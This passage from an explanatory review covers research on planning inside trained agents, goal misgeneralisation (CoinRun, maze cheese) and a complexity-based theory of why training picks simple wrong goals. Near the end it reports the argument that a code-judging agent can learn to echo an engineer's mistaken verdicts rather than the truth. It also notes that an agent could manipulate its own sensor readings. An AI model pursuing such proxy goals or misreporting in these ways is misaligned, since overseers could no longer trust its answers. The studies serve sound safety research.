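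In a simplified version of the earlier example, the network first marks "right" in column 2, where the box is, and in column 5, next to the target. The forward kernel extends the plan from column 2 to column 3, and the backward kernel extends it from column 5 to column 4, so the two halves meet. Other kernels add turns by spreading activity between channels for different directions. These turning kernels have smaller weights, so a path goes straight where it can.

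Walls produce negative activity, which stops a path from running through them. If a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activity back along it, weakening it until an alternative can replace it. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive where part of a plan was about to fade. This prevented the fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones. In one level, the network then tried to route a box through a wall.

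If two routes are possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other wherever the routes conflict. A slightly stronger route therefore grows stronger and eliminates the other. Removing the connections responsible left both routes active. This mechanism appeared after about 19 million of the network's 2 billion training steps. Four other separately trained networks developed similar channels and kernels.

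The network's criterion for choosing between paths agrees with the reward in ordinary levels but can differ from it in artificial ones. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the path channels do not appear to record a path's length. The network usually chooses short paths because their two ends meet first. In one artificial case, the network was given two partly completed paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one.

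### The difference between a plan and a model

The plan that the probes decode predicts the agent's own behaviour. It might show that the agent will push a box right, but not what would happen if the agent pushed the box up instead, which a transition function has to cover as well.

The kernels come closer to this because they encode where a box would land after a push in any of the four directions. They count as part of a world model inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found this knowledge about movement built into a procedure for finding routes, but they did not identify a component that takes any board and any action and produces the next board.

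What the network learned extends only partly to larger boards. It trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the surrounding walls, and could solve a simple zigzag level up to 15 × 15. On larger boards, activity faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the weights that update the stored numbers by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It had learned the right rule for how boxes move but applied it too weakly over long distances.

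The researchers could not interpret 21 of the network's channels. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another and then returning to the first, but the researchers do not know how the network determines when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

The network's design may have made planning easier to learn. It stores information square by square and passes it between neighbours, which suits a game where each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

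### Look-ahead in a chess network

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are less closely tied to a spatial layout. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the researchers used only the network that suggests moves. This network had learned by imitating the results of searches guided by an earlier network. The study therefore shows that a network can learn look-ahead from a system that already looks ahead, which is different from learning it through reward alone.

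Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 difficult chess puzzles that the network solved. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. Before the sacrifice, the network's activity on the rook's future square already had a large effect on its choice of move. The researchers replaced the activity on such squares with activity from a slightly altered position. The average reduction in the odds of the correct first move was equivalent to its probability falling from 50% to 13%. A probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a randomly initialised network.

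*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though this look-ahead behavior varies greatly between positions.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Interfering with look-ahead made the correct move less likely, so look-ahead still influenced the output, but later layers tended to favour safer moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network estimated its winning chances to be higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

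Reducing the network's emphasis on avoiding threats recovered 72% of the lost solutions. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. For the puzzles the network got wrong, Sandmann and colleagues found that the training target would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. The failures therefore came from what the network had learned elsewhere, rather than from the target. An intervention can show that a plan affects an agent's choice, but other parts of the network may still determine what the agent does.

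### Language models as agents

Larger agents are often language models, which makes it harder to tell what reward contributes. These models learn to predict text before any reinforcement learning. Zhu notes that this can give them information about states and the outcomes of actions, although a model that predicts plausible text may still be wrong about what an action would do. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes several methods that explicitly train language agents to predict the next state or to match simulated outcomes to real ones. A world model found in a language agent is therefore not evidence that reward alone can build one.

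Recent studies show that a language model can contain information that has little control over its actions. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent saw only the adjacent cells. The researchers trained probes to read the value of each move, based on the shortest route through the part of the map the agent had seen. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of situations.

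Luo and colleagues then tried to steer the models, as Bush and colleagues had steered the Sokoban agent, but adding the probe's direction to the activity had small and inconsistent effects. They had more success with a direction based on how the activity shifted when the values of moves changed, such as when a cell became blocked. Using the probe to decide when to steer this way raised one model's score in a simulated online shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

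The best direction for reading a variable may therefore be a poor one for changing what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same problem in their Sokoban network. Editing the agent-movement channels directly changed the action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. They concluded that the probe had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

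Another problem is that a powerful probe might work out the plan itself. To limit this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a decoder that predicts all the steps of a plan at once. The decoder can't use its earlier answers to work out later steps, so a coherent plan is more likely to have come from the model's activity.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model that reasoned in text before each move. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began reasoning, probes predicted with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, which is unsurprising because the prompt included the grid and stated whether the agent had the key. After reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89% for these two facts and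 from 35% to 13% for the agent's exact location.

The model's actions nevertheless became more consistent with its apparent beliefs and preferences. Okcu and colleagues measured how much less value the chosen action had than the best action, given the location and other facts they had decoded with probes. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. This measure is rough because the researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices, and even after reasoning those preferences predicted only 45% of its actions in new cases.

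Editing the model's internal activity gave researchers limited control over its next move. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision had a much stronger effect, and the model tended to choose the action the new text supported. Part of the plan the model is using may therefore be in its written reasoning, which would not change when researchers edit its internal representation of the board.

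## How training selects simple policies before accurate ones

Goals develop during training, as the plans inside the Sokoban network did. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, the corner-seeker's failure, in trained agents. They suggested that agents often learn unintended goals because these are easier to learn than the intended ones. Elliott and colleagues have since formalised part of that suggestion in a theorem about when training selects a simple policy over a more accurate one.

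### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues modified the game so that the coin was always at the right end during training. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, varied enough that memorising sequences of moves would not have helped much.

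The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they did not ignore it completely. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar experiment in which placing training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

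In a maze, the unintended goal was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then trained agents with the cheese in a random cell within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Going to the cheese earned more reward in training before then, but the difference was too small to change the goal the agents learned.

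In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position was not a clue. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so the preference for colour must have come from the way the agent learned.

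In the fourth experiment, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

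It is difficult to say exactly what these agents were competent at. Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent with a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The policy and the critic therefore had different targets, and neither target was the coin. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

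Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for distinguishing an unintended goal from a loss of capability. It compares the hypothesis that an agent was heading for some cell with the hypothesis that it was following a fixed rule linking what it observed to a move. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent was above 99.9% for a path that led efficiently to the wrong cell, and about 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The test becomes impractical in large environments because it requires considering every goal the agent might have.

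### Levels that separate the two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze when training permits an unintended goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an optimal policy for the unintended goal can earn far less than the maximum return for the intended one. Mazes with the cheese away from the corner are usually distinguishing.

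Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 10 of every 1,000 training levels, and the return in each episode is between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner can be optimal in the other 990 levels. It loses at most 1 in each of the 10, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. The general theorem is that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the best return, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the unintended goal but does badly at the intended one once distinguishing levels become common.

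Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective, minimax regret, avoids this problem. Training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels, rather than the highest average return. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, however rare the level is. The corner policy does not meet this standard, because its regret can be close to 1 in a single level with the cheese outside the corner.

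The researchers compared the two objectives in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the unintended goal was "go to the dish". The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, produced goal misgeneralisation in the corner and keys worlds until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Training for much longer slightly reduced the share needed in the dish world.

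The regret-based methods kept a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret was high, and trained the agent on those levels more often. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels accumulate in the store. In the corner world, every version of the method generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the best possible return for each level exactly. It did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

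An exact calculation is rarely possible outside such simple worlds, so the more practical versions treated the best return the agent had achieved in a level as the best possible one. In the keys world, this estimate was often too low, because an agent seldom does well by luck in a level with few chests. The agent's regret then appeared small in the levels it most needed to practise. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

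All of these methods need distinguishing levels. When the training mixture had none, the editing method prevented goal misgeneralisation only if its edits could create some. The designers also need a reward that is correct in those levels, which may be hard to guarantee in situations they have not thought of.

The theorem about ordinary training shows only that training can end at the corner policy. Many other policies also come within 0.01 of the best average return, including some that reach the cheese in almost all levels and fail in a few arbitrary ones. Explaining why agents so often learn the corner policy requires a reason for training to favour it.

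### What makes a policy simple

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute is easier to learn. It might be easier because it depends on simpler features, as "move right" seems simpler than "find the coin", or because it provides feedback more often, which could explain why agents pursued keys. But the researchers had no independent measure of simplicity, and without one it is too easy to decide afterwards that whatever the agent learned was simpler.

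The local learning coefficient (LLC) is one such measure. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for a setting of a network's parameters at which the loss, the error that training reduces, is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and the LLC, written λ, describes how quickly:

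V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

In some cases the formula also has a logarithmic factor, but λ is still the main influence on how fast the volume shrinks.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 shrinks the area by a factor of 16, so λ = 1. If the loss is a²b⁴ instead, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, whatever the value of the other. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 now only halves the area, so λ = ¼. Both models have two parameters, but those of the model with the lower LLC can be set less precisely.

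Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC (λ) in bits. Halving an error that is already small requires about λ more bits to specify the parameters. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, as a² + b² does, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the output, so their λ can be far lower.

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret for a policy. A policy that ignores the cheese might have a lower LLC than one that follows it, because it could leave free many parameters that the cheese-following policy has to set precisely.

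### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Elliott and colleagues study an idealised learner that gives some weight to every possible parameter setting, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through the settings. The learner's initial weights are its prior, and it updates them all as it receives more trajectories, each of which is the record of one episode. After n trajectories, it multiplies the original weight of each setting by e^(−nG), where G is the setting's estimated regret. This is a form of Bayesian learning in which regret replaces the usual measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data.

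Because the trajectories may have come from other policies, the learner estimates a particular policy's regret by giving more weight to trajectories that policy would have been more likely to produce. These weights depend only on action probabilities, so the learner does not need to know the environment's transition function.

The total weight near a given policy depends on two things. Its regret G contributes a factor of e^(−nG). The other factor is the number of nearby settings that do almost as well. A setting with extra regret well below 1/n keeps most of its weight relative to the best one nearby, and a setting with much more than that loses nearly all of it. By the definition of the LLC, the volume of settings with extra regret below 1/n is proportional to n^(−λ). The total weight is therefore roughly e^(−nG) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

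F ≈ nG + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and a region with lower free energy has more weight. Elliott and colleagues prove this formula for reinforcement learning, extending a result Sumio Watanabe proved for learning from independent samples.

Now compare a simple policy with a more accurate one. Let δG be the amount by which the simple policy's regret is higher, and δλ the amount by which its LLC is lower. The difference between their free energies is

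F(simple) − F(accurate) ≈ n δG − δλ log n

The accurate policy's advantage grows in proportion to n, while the simple policy's advantage grows only with log n. The simple policy therefore has more weight at first and loses its lead at a critical number of trajectories n\*, where

n\* / log n\* = δλ / δG

Suppose the complexity gap δλ is 98, the difference between the first two policies in Elliott and colleagues' experiment, and the regret gap δG is assumed to be 0.1. The ratio δλ/δG is then 980, and n\* is about 8,900.

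| Trajectories | Accurate policy's advantage (0.1 × n) | Simple policy's advantage (98 × log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 745 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 881 |
| 8,900 | 890 | 891 |
| 9,800 | 980 | 901 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 971 |

The switch is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm. At 8,000 trajectories, the simple policy's free energy is lower by about 80, so it has about e⁸⁰ times as much weight as the accurate policy. At 9,800, the accurate policy has more weight by a similar factor. Elliott and colleagues call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition.

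The formula may explain why goal misgeneralisation depends so much on the mixture of training levels. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner policy and the cheese policy have the same regret, so δG is zero. The simpler policy then has more weight however many trajectories the learner sees, and its lead keeps growing. If the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, δG is positive, and enough data will eventually give the cheese policy more weight. If the levels that distinguish the two policies become a hundred times rarer, so that δG falls from 0.1 to 0.001, n\* rises from 8,900 to about 1.4 million. Choosing levels by regret lowers n\* because it raises the share of levels in which the two policies earn different amounts.

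This explanation fits the experiments by Langosco and colleagues and by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. It assumes that "go to the corner" is a simpler policy than "go to the cheese" for their networks, which seems likely, but neither group measured the complexity of the policies.

### Three policies in an empty room

Elliott and colleagues measured both regret and complexity in a simplified version of the corner world. The grid was 13 × 13, with a wall around the edge that left 11 × 11 open cells. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the discount factor was 0.98 in the main experiment. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a randomly chosen cell in the other 60%. They trained the network with a standard model-free policy-gradient method. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of agent and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

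Behaviour did not improve smoothly. The agent typically went through three policies, staying with each for a long time before switching quite quickly to the next:

- **Up or left.** The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are. It ends up in the top-left corner, often after wasting moves against a wall.
- **Corner.** The agent takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies in that direction.
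- **Cheese.** The agent takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

The theory predicts that regret should fall at each switch and that the LLC should rise. The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 training runs, at six points during each stage, and found the expected pattern:

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | 126 | 47 |
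| Cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC estimates for the two later policies varied a lot, but their averages are far apart. The LLC also doesn't appear to be a linear function of regret. If it were, it would have changed by the same amount per unit of regret at both switches, and the researchers rejected that hypothesis (p ≈ 0.0001).

An agent can pursue the unintended goal of reaching the corner for a long time, even though 60% of its episodes put the cheese in a random place. In the run that Elliott and colleagues use as their main example, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates. If training had stopped then, the designers would have had an agent that navigated efficiently but pursued the wrong goal. With more training, it learned to follow the cheese. When the cheese is always in the corner, the reward gives the agent no incentive to make this change.

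Agents sometimes skipped one or more of the three stages. With a discount factor of 0.99 and randomly placed cheese in 60% or 70% of episodes, they went directly from "up or left" to following the cheese. When every episode had randomly placed cheese, there was no reason to favour the corner, and neither early policy appeared.

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner policy and the cheese policy are both optimal in those episodes, so both have zero regret, and regret can't be used to tell which one the agent has. The LLC estimate still often jumped or suddenly changed direction when the agent switched between them. If this holds more widely, the LLC could help detect a change of goal before the agent meets a situation that exposes it. But these estimates were much noisier, both within and between runs, and the pattern did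 not always appear.

After the agent had learned to follow the cheese, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run, while the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. The overall size of the network's weights kept growing throughout, so shrinking weights cannot explain the fall. This is some evidence that training compresses a policy, in the sense of finding a simpler parameter setting, even when the designer hasn't built that in. But in these runs the compression came after the agent had learned the intended goal, so it cannot have caused that learning. Earlier in training, the preference for simplicity seems to have worked against that goal by favouring policies that depended too little on where the cheese was.

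### From the ideal learner to a trained network

The free energy formula describes a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. Actual training follows the gradient between nearby settings, and can get stuck at a poor policy because no small change improves it. Nobody has proved that actual training favours the same policies as the learner in the formula. Elliott and colleagues use the theory to make predictions about ordinary training, and one of these, that the LLC would rise, was correct.

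The critical number may help explain the order in which policies appear, but it does not predict how long training will take. To compare the two kinds of learning, Elliott and colleagues count every trajectory the network trained on, with 9,600 in each update. A formula they fitted to their results gives about 990 updates for the move from "up or left" to the corner policy, or more than 9 million trajectories. The illustration above, which used the same complexity gap, gave 8,900 trajectories. Reducing the assumed regret gap to a hundredth of its value raises this only to 1.4 million.

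According to the fitted formula, raising the share of random cheese placements from 40% to 70% delays the move to the corner policy by about 200 updates. Elliott and colleagues argue that moving the cheese more often strengthens the agent's incentive to abandon "up or left", so something other than the size of the incentive must affect how quickly the policy changes.

Some evidence from supervised learning, where networks learn from labelled examples, suggests that ordinary training by gradient descent can favour a low LLC. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all make training less likely to settle in a narrow minimum. These settings led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks ended up with almost no error on their training data. The experiment did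 not involve rewards or goals.

The theorem also limits the role of chance in the environment by assuming that no possible trajectory earns more than the best average return from its starting state. A deterministic environment satisfies this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but one with a slippery floor does not. Suppose the cheese is one step away, each step fails one time in ten, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best average return is about 0.989, but an agent whose first step succeeds earns 1. Elliott and colleagues say that going much beyond this condition will require new techniques.

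For the formula to apply to a policy that is only locally optimal, the policy must meet a further condition, which limits how much the estimates of its regret can vary. The corner policy is at best locally optimal when the cheese can be outside the corner, so someone has to check the condition before applying the formula to it. The same check is needed for each of the other unintended goals that make the formula interesting.

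The LLC values are estimates. The researchers make many small random changes to the trained parameters, keeping them close to their original values, and measure how much the regret rises on average. A larger rise means a higher LLC. The estimate probably has a bias that depends on the size of the changes, and nobody knows how large that bias is. The estimate also has its usual meaning only if the agent is near a local minimum of regret, which a long plateau in training suggests but does not prove.

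Even an exact LLC would not show whether the agent had a world model, because the cheese-following rule from the grid room would succeed here without predicting anything. The cheese policy's value of 329 measures how precisely the network's parameters have to be set for that behaviour, whether or not they contain any predictions. The policy with the lowest value ignored the positions of both the agent and the cheese, so its low complexity came from leaving out the room rather than from modelling it compactly.

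## How a goal depends on what the world model tracks

In Elliott and colleagues' empty room, the two simplest policies ignored where the cheese was, so neither could have pursued it. The main argument that goals depend on world models generalises this point:

1. An agent chooses each action from its memory state, which includes whatever it has taken in from its latest observation.
2. If two situations produce the same memory state, the agent chooses in the same way in both.
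3. If the intended goal calls for different actions in the two situations, the agent must choose badly in at least one of them.
4. An agent that pursues the intended goal in both must therefore have a different memory state in each.

Merging two states in memory can prevent an agent from pursuing one goal but not another. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" both require running right when the coin is at the end. When the coin is on a ledge overhead, only getting to the end requires running right. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish these two situations can't pursue the coin in both, but it can still head for the end of the level.

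The argument is sound, and Nayebi's theorem about harmful merges gives a lower bound on the regret they cause. But an agent can sometimes put off distinguishing the merged states. Suppose it starts in the centre of the grid room and has forgotten which of the two top corners holds the cheese. It can visit one corner and then, if the episode continues, the other. With γ = 0.9 its average return is about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for an agent that remembers, but it reaches the cheese every time. If the other corner holds a bell, the agent has to tell the two corners apart before it reaches either in order to go to the cheese first.

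### Detection without prediction

The argument supports the claim that an agent must be able to distinguish situations, which is only part of having a world model. It does not cover the effects of the agent's actions.

Like the cheese-following rule, a thermostat needs no predictions. It distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough", and its target stays the same through changes it doesn't represent, such as a different room or season. But if an installer mistakenly wires it to an air conditioner, it will keep cooling a cold room indefinitely.

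An agent can learn to reach a target by habit, without detecting it. If the cheese is always behind the blue door, the agent can learn to turn left at the stairs and go through that door. This works until someone moves the cheese.

What an agent needs to track depends on what changes. A habit is enough in a fixed building, and detecting the target is enough if only the target moves. If the effects of the agent's actions change, it needs to predict or relearn. Prediction also helps if the goal concerns something the agent can't sense yet, such as whether the cheese will still be fresh tomorrow. The argument from merged states therefore shows that a stable goal requires some information about the world, but not a full world model.

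### Goals that training cannot tell apart

An agent may also track the target but pursue something else. If it represents both the coin and the end of the level, it could pursue either. The CoinRun agents did not ignore the coin completely, but they generally ran past it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines when training leaves this choice open. It describes training as a set of distributions, each a version of the environment, such as one that places coins in a certain way. The environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two utility functions if, in every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. "Coin" and "end of the level" meet this definition if the coin is at the end of every training level.

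Their Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent optimal in all the training distributions. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended utility function U and another one, Ũ, and that in some new distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. Then training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in that distribution.

The proof constructs such an agent, with an accurate model of the environment and behaviour that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so the procedure cannot rule it out. In the new distribution, the agent competently pursues Ũ and performs very badly according to U, even though its world model is accurate.

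The lemma shows what training may do, assuming that the procedure is indifferent between all optimal agents. Real training is not, since it can favour simple policies, for example, so the learner's biases help determine which optimal agent it produces. The definition is also strict, since a single training distribution that separates the two goals removes the ambiguity. In practice this is not enough, because agents trained with the cheese occasionally outside the corner still learned to head for the corner.

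*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes an attempt to correct maze agents with feedback from a language model. When the cheese stayed within a small region, the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location, and the feedback could not correct its behaviour. The agents learned a location instead of a feature whatever the training method, perhaps because location is simpler to learn or more prominent in what they observe. The same training procedure might also produce different goals in different runs. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this a serious concern for advanced AI, because two equally capable agents could differ only in situations nobody had tested.

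Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer's verdicts determine its reward. If every verdict in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward, but the two goals lead to different answers on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the reward favours the second goal, which is the wrong one. Under the assumptions of their Theorem 5.1, every optimal agent then gives the answer the engineer would give.

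### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that appears to track one target but pursue two. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on mazes with cheese placed randomly within the top-right 5 × 5 region. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated at some square.

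The network reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes and often went to the corner in the others. Three distances predicted which it would do with 82% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the separating square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese. Only the number of steps affects the return, but the straight-line distance made a difference even after the researchers controlled for steps, so cheese that was close but hard to reach still attracted the network.

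About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 picture of the maze. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 channels in which activity marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the separating square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. The move still changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels must also carry other information.

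A second test, averaged over every square of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. Replacing the activity changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Doing the same to 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

The researchers also tried to redirect the agent by removing the cheese and setting a single activation in one channel to a high value at a chosen position. The agent often went there. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for this edit and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates, since an agent with a 0.65 probability of making the right move at each of ten steps would follow the whole path only about 1% of the time.

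Putting real cheese at the chosen position worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. In many mazes, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

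Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The results fit at least as well with the channels recording where the cheese is and later layers determining whether the agent goes there. Moving the mark would then be like deceiving the agent about where the cheese is, and subtracting it would be like hiding the cheese. On either reading, the agent's pursuit of the cheese depends on information that tracks the cheese, as the argument from merged states predicts. That information does not determine whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

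*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, traces part of that contest to a later layer. High activity in one channel there makes the agent go up. When the cheese was in the training region, it was almost certainly in that direction if activity was high. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of mazes with high activity, but usually missed the cheese. A similar channel for "right" gave the correct direction to the cheese in 98% of mazes with the cheese in the training region and 33% of the others, but the agent followed it in 98% of both. The comparison is rough, because the separating squares were also closer to the cheese in the first group.

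The author then set the "up" channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the change. In 15.7% of all the mazes, it found cheese it had previously missed, and in 3.5% it missed cheese it had previously found. Part of the misgeneralisation therefore came from a signal that stopped indicating the cheese outside the training region, while later layers kept using it as before.

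### Translating a goal into a new model

In these experiments the agent's categories stay the same, but de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces the model in which its designers stated its goal. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

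Designers could avoid this ontology shift by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the model. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about the environment and an agent with such a goal may try to manipulate its readings. The alternative is to translate the goal. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state o of the old one. The new state is then worth

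U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc uses a second map, from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. For example, one can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old transition function and translating the result back. The method compares this prediction with the new model's own. It does the same for sensor readings, then repeats both comparisons with the two models' roles swapped. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

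de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The first two columns below give the best map from ten runs of a simple search. The others apply it to de Blanc's goal and to a different one, standing in the third cell.

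| New cell | Corresponds to old cell | Worth if the goal was old cell 4 | Worth if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over, since the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. The other goal is harder to translate, because the old third cell was both third from the left and second from the right. The map gives the highest value to the second cell from the right and half that value to the middle cell, but the old goal doesn't determine whether that is correct.

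de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. A further limit follows from how it chooses the map, which depends only on predictions and never on utilities. If two new states look and behave almost alike, the method will tend to match them to the same old state, however much the difference between them matters.

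### Real coins and fake ones

Suppose an agent's model has two states, "coin" and "no coin", with utilities of 1 and 0. It has collected 1,000 coins, all of them real. It then learns that fake coins exist, and its new model separates the two kinds. At least two goals extend the old one:

| State | Cases so far | Any coin | Real coins only |
|---|---|---|---|
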